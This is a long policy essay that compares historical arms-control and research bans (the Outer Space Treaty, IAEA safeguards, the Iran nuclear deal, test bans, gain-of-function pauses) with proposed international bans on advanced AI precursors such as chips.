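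A bigger difference is that AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next one. Maas suggests that restraint came more easily in the past when a technology needed long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way. An Antarctic oil company would have to spend money for many years before it sold any oil, and its shareholders could lose patience even without a treaty.

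## Does a ban hold with little inspection? Outer space

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but gives nobody the right to look inside a satellite, even though governments that agreed to it had already opened their Antarctic stations to each other's inspectors. The treaty has 117 members, including the United States, Russia and China (Danagoulian, 2025, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*). No country is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In November 2026, however, German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to do so within weeks.

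### What the treaty forbids

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits members from placing in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, and from stationing such weapons anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not ban building a weapon meant for orbit. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains that it also doesn't prohibit a nuclear missile from passing through space to a target. Conventional weapons in orbit are legal too. Some countries have deployed space weapons, and experts want the treaty updated, according to PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026).

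The treaty's inspection rights mostly cover the Moon, where nobody has built a station. Article XII, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, opens stations and vehicles there to other members, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice. It does not cover satellites orbiting the Earth. Article X lets a country ask to watch another's launches, but the host can refuse.

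This is a precursor ban if the end state is a nuclear explosion in space, though putting the bomb in orbit is a very late precursor. If the end state is an armed satellite, the treaty bans the result itself. Either way, a government may lawfully design the weapon, test the rocket with a dummy warhead and store the finished satellite near a launch pad. It breaks Article IV only when the satellite reaches orbit, minutes after lift-off. The ban also does not cover a missile that carries a warhead from the ground into space and explodes it there, which would cause the same harm.

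A rule that applied this late was easier to accept because neither superpower had to give up a missile or close a laboratory. An AI law that applied only on release would also be easier to accept, but it would share the EU AI Act's gap for systems that companies keep in-house. That gap is arguably worse than the one in Article IV, because an AI system kept in-house might act on its own, unlike a warhead in storage.

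### Why nobody inspects satellites

President Eisenhower proposed a ban in 1960 and insisted on verification through the United Nations. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes how Eisenhower's successor dropped that demand. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test named Starfish Prime. The radiation damaged or destroyed at least eight of the two dozen satellites that were in orbit or were launched soon afterwards.

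A committee of American officials still advised unanimously against any ban. They feared that inspectors would expose the country's spy satellites, which were so secret that the government did not acknowledge the agency in charge of them until 1992. The United States also had no instrument that could detect a warhead in orbit. President Kennedy overruled the committee and asked what the country could find out with its own equipment. In September 1963, a Soviet diplomat privately told an American official that the Soviet Union was wary of inspections too. The American replied that the United States would not insist on them, and the Soviet foreign minister soon publicly proposed a ban. The UN General Assembly adopted it as a resolution that October, and the treaty later repeated its wording.

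Kennedy was probably right that the alternative was no agreement. His officials expected to reconsider if the danger grew, and one adviser thought 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be reason to worry. There are now 16,946 payloads in orbit, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026). The Pentagon planned a spacecraft that could approach foreign satellites, perhaps with a nuclear detector on board, but lost the funding during the Vietnam War and never flew one. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 1967 that the country must learn to detect nuclear weapons in orbit "with or without a treaty", according to *The Orbital Bombing System*, a document in the CIA's archive.

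### The missile that came down early

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls on its target. In the 1960s Soviet engineers developed one that would put its warhead into a low orbit, about 100 miles up, and then fire a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed an orbit. Americans called this a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. It could approach the United States from the south, which the early-warning radars did not cover.

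American intelligence followed the Soviet tests from the start. Hughes's 1967 State Department memo, *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, dates the first test to December 1965 and the first probable success in orbit to January 1967, the month governments signed the treaty. According to Time's *Defense The Space Bomb*, the United States tracked eleven launches over 14 months before disclosing them publicly.

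The announcement came on 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the treaty took effect. In *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit". He said this was a fractional orbit and therefore not a violation.

The treaty does not contain the words "full orbit". Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the government's space council, pointed this out the next day in a memo that is in the same White House file as McNamara's transcript. He argued that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it is high and fast enough to circle the Earth, even if somebody then brings it down.

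Officials had a simpler defence, which was that nobody had evidence that the Soviet tests carried nuclear warheads, and Article IV prohibits only objects that do. Even Welsh agreed that an empty missile was legal. The State Department went further in its guidance to embassies on 10 November, advising that even a test with a live warhead would not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff recommended "soft pedalling" this distinction because he thought it might cause trouble later, since the same missile could clearly circle the Earth more than once.

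So the Soviet Union probably did not breach the treaty, but the United States helped to narrow it. In practice, a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit became a ban on keeping them there in peacetime. American officials could use radar to determine whether a missile had completed a full orbit, but not what it carried, so they adopted an interpretation based on the missile's path.

They had other reasons to be lenient. McNamara thought the weapon was poor, since it was much less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead, and new over-the-horizon radars would give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The United States had considered building its own and decided against it. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* credits the administration with protecting a young treaty from opportunistic accusations. That may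 be fair, but the essay also notes that the United States had nuclear-armed interceptors designed to explode in space, and a narrow reading of the treaty kept those legal too.

The Soviet Union deployed its missile in 1968. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, its government also argued that the weapon would never complete an orbit. A memo released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, shows that in the mid-1960s U.S. officials already expected Moscow to say that merely possessing orbital rockets was compatible with the 1963 resolution.

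In 1979 the two governments tried to close the gap by moving the rule to an earlier stage. Their second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, would have banned developing, testing or deploying systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles" (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The Soviet Union would have had to eliminate twelve of its 18 launchers for these missiles within eight months, and could have converted the other six for testing ordinary missiles. Spy satellites can count launchers, so this rule would have been far easier to check than one about what a warhead does in flight. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but the Soviet Union retired the missiles in the early 1980s anyway.

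### China's test in 2021

In July 2021 China launched a rocket that carried a hypersonic glider most of the way round the world. The glider came down in China, reportedly about two dozen miles from its target. The *Financial Times* first reported the test that October. China's foreign ministry said it had tested a reusable spacecraft, while American officials described a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead.

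Nobody produced evidence of a warhead on the test flight, so it did not breach Article IV under any reading. China could also already rely on an interpretation that Washington had supplied in 1967. The Space Review concludes that this precedent rules out a legal complaint against China or Russia even if they deploy such weapons. The precedent had already shaped the American response to Russia's newer missiles. Another article in The Space Review points out that the State Department condemned several of those missiles as violations of a different treaty but did not invoke Article IV.

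American sensors evidently tracked the Chinese flight well, but they would probably have missed a real warhead inside the glider, as radar would have in 1967. Inspectors under MIRI's draft would have similar trouble telling whether chips were training a model or running one.

### The alleged Russian weapon

In February 2022, Russia launched the satellite Kosmos 2553 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is intense. Russia describes it as a surveillance satellite. American officials said in 2024 that it was testing parts for a nuclear weapon that could destroy other satellites. They did not claim that a working bomb was in orbit, and without one the satellite is probably legal.

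In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm Article IV. Their draft also called on governments not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, which would have extended the rule to a precursor, at least politically. Thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russian diplomats said they wanted a ban on all weapons in space. The veto did not breach the treaty or change its meaning, but it showed that the council could do little if Russia did break the rule.

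The accusations became more specific in 2026. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed satellite (David's *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026)). On 23 November, three German news organisations reported that NATO members' intelligence services expected Russia to launch one before the end of the year. The satellite, Sputnik-S, has supposedly been in the Moscow region since it was assembled several years ago (The Express Tribune's *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite, German media say* (2026)). If so, Russia could comply fully with the ban until the morning it launched the satellite.

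The public evidence is thin. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) treats the German investigation as corroborating earlier reporting by the American columnist David Ignatius, but both may rest on the same intelligence. In *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, Cook (2026) found that German agencies would neither confirm nor deny the story. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole for *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that he knew of no evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit.

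Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda and said that Russia "strictly adheres" to the treaty (Cotterell, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*). Russia has not offered an interpretation of the treaty that would make an armed satellite legal, so launching one would be a plain breach. Nor has it announced that it will withdraw, though the treaty allows withdrawal on a year's notice. The denials suggest that the ban still has some political influence, even without inspectors.

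The ban may be under more strain now because nuclear weapons in orbit have become more useful. McNamara saw no sense in keeping bombs in orbit when missiles were more accurate. Today Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, and Huber counts 7,852 of them in steady operation. An enemy can't win by shooting them down one at a time, but one nuclear explosion would immediately reach about 20 percent of the band of space where low satellites fly, and its radiation could damage others for months or years. It would also damage the attacker's own satellites. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, add that the two superpowers behind the treaty have lost influence and that the United States has been abandoning other agreements.

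### Could anyone prove it?

Radars and telescopes would spot a new satellite within hours, but they would not show whether it carried a warhead. To learn that, governments still depend on spies, intercepted messages and whatever they can photograph on the ground, and they are reluctant to publish such evidence.

Physicists have started to work on alternatives. Danagoulian proposes a detector about the size of a small suitcase, carried by a satellite that would follow the suspect satellite from four kilometres away. In Kosmos 2553's orbit, natural radiation would knock neutrons out of the uranium in a thermonuclear weapon. Over about a week, the detector should register five neutrons on average, which gives it a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. The inspecting country would not need permission, and American, Chinese and Russian satellites have flown that close to each other without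 causing a serious crisis. But the method depends on the strong radiation at that height.

Huber considers a harder case, a single warhead hidden among all the Starlink satellites. Inspector spacecraft would fire a weak beam of high-energy light at each satellite and look for the neutrons that a warhead would give off. Between 20 and 70 inspectors could check the whole network in five years, with a 90 percent chance of finding the warhead. Checking a random tenth of the satellites would take only 2 to 20 inspectors, but would have a 37 percent chance of exposing a country that had hidden five warheads. The plan needs the satellites' owners to cooperate and a type of laser that nobody has yet flown in space.

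Both systems are only designs, and they would find the weapon after it had reached orbit. An attacker who planned to use it immediately would not wait a week, let alone five years. The systems would be more useful against a country that kept a bomb in orbit as a standing threat. Inspecting satellites before launch would give earlier warning, but no agreement requires it.

The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), written with two other research groups, recommends combining several verification methods without reopening the treaty. It also suggests making the weapon less attractive, for example by building satellites that withstand radiation and can be replaced quickly. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2026 to hold talks on nuclear risk, and Cotterell thinks those talks could cover verification.

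### Who may mine the Moon?

The argument over space mining is only about how to interpret the treaty. Article II, in the text the FAA publishes, bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other part of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It does not mention ice, metals or anything else a company might mine.

In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while denying that this amounted to a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. Critics reply that a mine occupies a particular place and uses up what is there, and the Moon's accessible ice is concentrated near its poles.

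The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, adopt the supporters' reading, stating that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Dozens more countries have joined since, but not Russia or China. The Accords are not legally binding, but each signature makes the permissive reading look more normal. The stricter Moon Agreement of 1979 declares lunar resources the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, none of them a leading space power, and Saudi Arabia withdrew after signing the Accords.

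The Accords also provide for "safety zones", in which countries warn others about their work to avoid accidents. The zones are meant to be temporary and to respect free access, but one around the best ice could start to resemble territory. In 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, urged the agency to hurry with a lunar nuclear reactor, partly because he worried that China and Russia might build one first and declare a "keep-out zone". If any country enforced such a zone for years, the case that it had breached Article II would be much stronger than the case against a company that sells small amounts of lunar soil.

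A spacecraft in lunar orbit could photograph a mine, and Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty would let visitors walk around it, but such inspection would not settle whether mining counts as appropriation. An international ban on superintelligence could weaken in the same way if its members passed laws declaring that their own companies' systems were not superintelligent.

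## Can inputs be measured and inspected? Nuclear materials and tests

Nobody has a right to look inside a satellite, but inspectors have been checking uranium and plutonium for more than sixty years. People who want to ban AI precursors therefore rely heavily on nuclear examples. Hernández's *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* presents nuclear law as a model and lists 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, and "zero-yield tests", which presumably refers to the ban on nuclear explosions of any size. The figures are real, but none is a legal limit in a treaty now in force.

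### What the plutonium and uranium figures mean

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235, so a significant quantity could weigh 28 kilograms at weapons grade or 125 kilograms at the 20 percent minimum.

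A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The IAEA uses it to plan inspections, which should be frequent enough that a country can't divert that much between visits. For highly enriched uranium, that means about once a month.

A country may legally own far more than one significant quantity. Japan keeps over eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, more than a thousand significant quantities, and breaks no rule because it declares the material and lets inspectors check it. Diverting a single kilogram to a weapon would be a violation. The IAEA (2001) glossary states that it has no legal status.

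Experts also dispute the figures. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, critics argue for cutting the agency's figures by a factor of about eight. But halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the number of inspections, and the agency is short of money, so any change is politically contentious. The figures have stayed the same since at least 1980.

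### The missile export limits

The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries set up in 1987 and now has 35 members. According to its website, the MTCR is an informal understanding with no legal obligations and no system of verification. Members should almost always refuse to export rockets and drones above the two limits, but they completely rule out only the export of factories for making them. Members may build such missiles for themselves, and several have thousands.

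The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* credits the regime with slowing or stopping some missile programmes. Argentina, for instance, gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure. North Korea and Iran, which never joined, built missiles anyway. Reinterpretation has also weakened the limits. In 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they fell below the limits, which made the drones easier to sell.

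### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

Safeguards are the agency's checks that a country isn't using nuclear material for weapons. A country under full safeguards has to declare all of its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Plant operators then keep accounts, and inspectors check them at regular stocktakings:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

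Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure the radiation they give off and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up particles too small to see. In 1992, analysis of such particles indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, though its government had declared doing so only once. In 2023, inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent at a plant where Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent. Iran attributed the particles to an unintended fluctuation.

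The accounts rarely balance exactly at a plant that handles liquids or powders. In 2003 Japan announced that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant, about 25 significant quantities. Some had gone into waste, some had decayed, and the original estimates had been too high, but none had been stolen. A few months later officials revised the gap to 59 kilograms, still enough for several bombs. Inspectors rely on seals and cameras partly because accounting alone can't show whether missing material was stolen.

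A bigger weakness of safeguards until the 1990s was that inspectors mostly checked what governments chose to declare. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors found that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they already visited. Iraqi scientists had worked in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter, and had enriched the uranium with huge electromagnets. Few people were watching for this method because the United States, which had used it for the Hiroshima bomb, had abandoned it as inefficient.

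The agency responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of key equipment, and inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), without the protocol the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities. Checking a declared input was therefore much easier than showing that no undeclared input existed, and this difference came to light only because of a war.

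### The treaty permits enrichment

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls it the main barrier to making uranium usable in weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, does not ban enrichment, even though it would be an obvious step to ban.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article II bars all other members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept safeguards. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It doesn't mention enrichment, and American officials have denied that it creates a specific right to enrich, but Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium under inspection.

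The most important nuclear treaty therefore bans the end state and requires inspection of the precursor. This approach is closer to how ControlAI's draft bill treats chips than to the precursor bans Hernández had in mind. The treaty permitted enrichment because power stations need it, and because most countries would not have given up both nuclear weapons and control over their fuel.

The five nuclear-weapon states have never accepted the same scrutiny. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions about them covered only "selected facilities". Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would open their AI industries to international inspectors more fully than they have ever opened their nuclear industries.

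A country can also use the permitted precursors to get close to a bomb and then leave the treaty, which requires only three months' notice. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

### The Iran agreement

The nuclear agreement with Iran came closer to what Hernández described. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so 140 kilograms of it contain one kilogram of uranium-235. A plant that wasted none of that uranium-235 could produce 20 kilograms of uranium at 5 percent (the level of ordinary reactor fuel), 1.7 kilograms at 60 percent, or 1.1 kilograms at about 90 percent (weapons grade). Enriching uranium to 5 percent already removes most of the unwanted uranium, which is why negotiators cared about uranium far below weapons grade.

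In July 2015, Iran agreed with the European Union and six powers, including the United States, to limit its uranium enrichment. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years or keeping more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. That much gas contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. At 3.67 percent enrichment, it would hold about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount the IAEA counts as a significant quantity in highly enriched form.

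The agreement also covered steps before and after enrichment. Inspectors would monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret supplies of both. Iran agreed not to do research that could contribute to a nuclear explosive, including work on uranium metal.

Before the deal, the Obama administration estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The caps lengthened that time to at least a year for the first decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the issue in the White House, said the aim was to leave enough time for other countries to respond.

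Iran kept to the agreement, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments one at a time, and it stopped carrying them out altogether in February 2021, as the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts. It started enriching to 60 percent that April and removed the agency's extra monitoring equipment in June 2022. The table compares the agreement's caps with Iran's position just before Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025.

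| | 2015 limit or estimate | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 9,874.9 kg |
| Centrifuges for enrichment | 5,060 | More than 20,000 installed |
| Time to enough material for one bomb | At least a year | Probably less than a week |

The stockpile was nearly 49 times the cap. It included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, which would contain about ten significant quantities of uranium-235.

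Inspectors had little trouble measuring most of this. The IAEA published new figures every few months, and everyone could see that the limits were being exceeded. The agreement collapsed because one party left and another then openly broke the rules, and inspectors couldn't prevent either.

CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* points out that Iran could return to compliance by diluting uranium or removing centrifuges, but its engineers would keep what they had learned. State Department officials thought that even a full return to the caps would leave Iran less than a year from having enough material for a bomb, because it now knew how to run better centrifuges. Similarly, if an AI agreement lapsed for a few years, companies could keep the better algorithms they developed in that time.

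The Congressional Research Service cautions that the one-year figure assumed Iran would use its declared plants, whereas American officials long thought it more likely to use a secret one. The figure also excluded the work of turning the material into a working weapon, which US intelligence agencies believed Iran had halted in 2003. The caps lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they may not be the reason it didn't build one.

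### Iran since the attacks

On 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli attack, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but never got there. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

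American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026, and a memorandum ended that war in June. Neither campaign removed the uranium. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that inspectors had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter and had been unable to track the highly enriched stockpile for a year and a half. Satellite images have shown vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to store much of it.

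In September the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran blames the attacks for inspectors' loss of access. Western governments reply that nothing technical now prevents inspectors from returning. They also maintain that older UN resolutions, reinstated in 2025, oblige Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026), which Iran disputes. On the Western reading, the legal limit is stricter than it was in 2015, but nobody can check whether Iran is complying.

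A new agreement looks unlikely for now. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that American intelligence agencies estimated in 2026 that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, an estimate unchanged since the summer of 2025. It covers the whole weapon, so it isn't comparable with the earlier estimate of less than a week for the material.

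### The test bans

A nuclear test is a later step toward a bomb than enrichment, and a country can sometimes skip it. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, and South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test. A test ban does more to stop countries from developing advanced weapons, such as compact hydrogen bombs, than simple ones, because engineers are less willing to trust an advanced design that hasn't been tested.

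The first test ban, in 1963, covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1974 they agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but they soon argued about the measurements. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion of the same size looked bigger on distant instruments. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the 1974 treaty took effect in 1990.

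The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets no numerical limit on explosive yield. Article I, as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty doesn't define an explosion, but the main nuclear powers took the ban to rule out any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, a standard known as "zero yield".

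The nuclear test ban treaty has 178 ratifications, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea among them. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. This rule effectively gives each of the 44 countries a veto. MIRI's draft avoids that mistake by starting with few countries.

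Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out nuclear explosions since 1996, and none of them had signed the treaty. Most governments now treat testing as unacceptable, although Trump ordered preparations in October 2025 for American tests, and Russian officials began planning a response.

### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. More than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready. Seismometers detect vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and infrasound sensors pick up very low-pitched sounds in the air. Other stations check for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

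The network's best trial has been North Korea's six announced nuclear tests, from October 2006 to September 2017, all of which it detected. Twenty-two seismic stations registered the first, although it was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT and only part of the network was working. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada, about 7,500 kilometres away, picked up traces of radioactive xenon. The network found no such gas after the second test, in 2009, but analysts still concluded that the explosion was nuclear, because secretly assembling and exploding thousands of tonnes of conventional explosive would have been very hard. In 2013 a Japanese station detected radioactive xenon 55 days after the third test. The sixth test was by far the largest, probably equivalent to well over 100,000 tonnes of TNT.

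Prompt detection led to sanctions but didn't stop the tests. If the treaty were in force, its members could also vote to send inspectors to a suspected site.

The network is much less useful for explosions with yields near zero. An explosion equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT, inside a steel chamber underground, could break the zero-yield rule without any distant station detecting it. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes all the signatories as compliant, but in 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it. A limit of one kiloton would have been easier to check than a complete ban, but it would have allowed governments to carry out thousands of small tests.

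### How AI differs from uranium

Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If critics are right that a significant quantity should be nearer 1 kilogram, bomb designers have cut the amount needed roughly sixfold since 1945. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers cut the computing power they need by the same factor in less than two years. AI chips are also scarce, and inspectors could count them, but companies already own millions and use most of them for ordinary business.

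Material accounting also depends on uranium being impossible to copy. If a thief takes ten kilograms, a stocktaking may reveal the loss. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Inspectors could monitor where training happens, but they could not use stocktaking to account for finished models.

Nuclear activity also leaves physical evidence that is hard to confuse with anything else, such as particles of enriched uranium on a wall or radioactive xenon in the air. A data centre, by contrast, gives off heat whether its chips are doing banned or permitted work.

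Governments also understood nuclear weapons before they wrote the rules that lasted. In 1946 the United States proposed putting uranium mines and enrichment plants under an international authority, because its advisers doubted that inspections alone would be enough. The Soviet Union refused and tested its first bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. The comprehensive test ban came after more than 2,000 test explosions, and France and China each completed a last series of tests before signing.

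Officials learned from decades of nuclear weapons work which materials to watch and roughly how much of each was dangerous, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

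## Can a line be drawn through research? Gain-of-function pauses

An official who wants to prevent a dangerous experiment has to judge it before anyone knows the result, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium. Since 2012 the US government has tried to screen research that could make viruses and bacteria more dangerous. It has mostly relied on withholding funding rather than outlawing the work.

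Biologists use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such changes are harmless or useful. Bacteria that make human insulin have gained a function, and so have the flu strains that vaccine manufacturers breed to grow quickly. In policy debates the phrase usually means research that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Even that meaning covers routine work, because studying how tuberculosis resists a drug can involve bacteria that resist it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) blames the phrase's ambiguity for a decade of confusion in policy and public debate.

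### The flu researchers' own pause

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were preparing to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu. They had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. The US government had no general policy on such research. Its biosecurity advisers asked the journals to leave out some details, then changed their minds in March 2012, and the journals published both papers in full.

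That January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had promised to stop for 60 days. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) announced the pause, which covered H5N1 research "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals" and experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. Researchers could continue to work on every other kind of flu, and on H5N1 if they did not make it more contagious.

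The 60-day pause lasted a year. By October, some of the leading researchers wanted to resume the work. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, noted that Dutch advisers still considered the containment at Fouchier's laboratory adequate. Canada's public health agency, however, had decided that viruses of this kind required the highest level of containment.

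On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause over. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. But the scientists had imposed the pause on themselves, so they could decide when its aims had been met.

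Fouchier planned to restart part of his work within weeks, using money from outside the United States. Kawaoka had to wait because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had not finished its rules. NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued them that February. Senior HHS officials would review any proposal expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. In August, the department extended the review to another bird flu, H7N9.

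To get funding, researchers had to show that the virus they wanted to make could evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the department's criteria. If a virus would never appear outside a laboratory, studying it mainly protects people against an accident in that laboratory.

### The 2014 funding pause

In 2014 federal laboratories disclosed that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. These incidents made people doubt that even the best laboratories could safely handle an enhanced pathogen, though none of them had involved one. On 17 October the White House stopped federal funding for research "reasonably anticipated" to give influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause MERS and SARS, "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals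 via the respiratory route".

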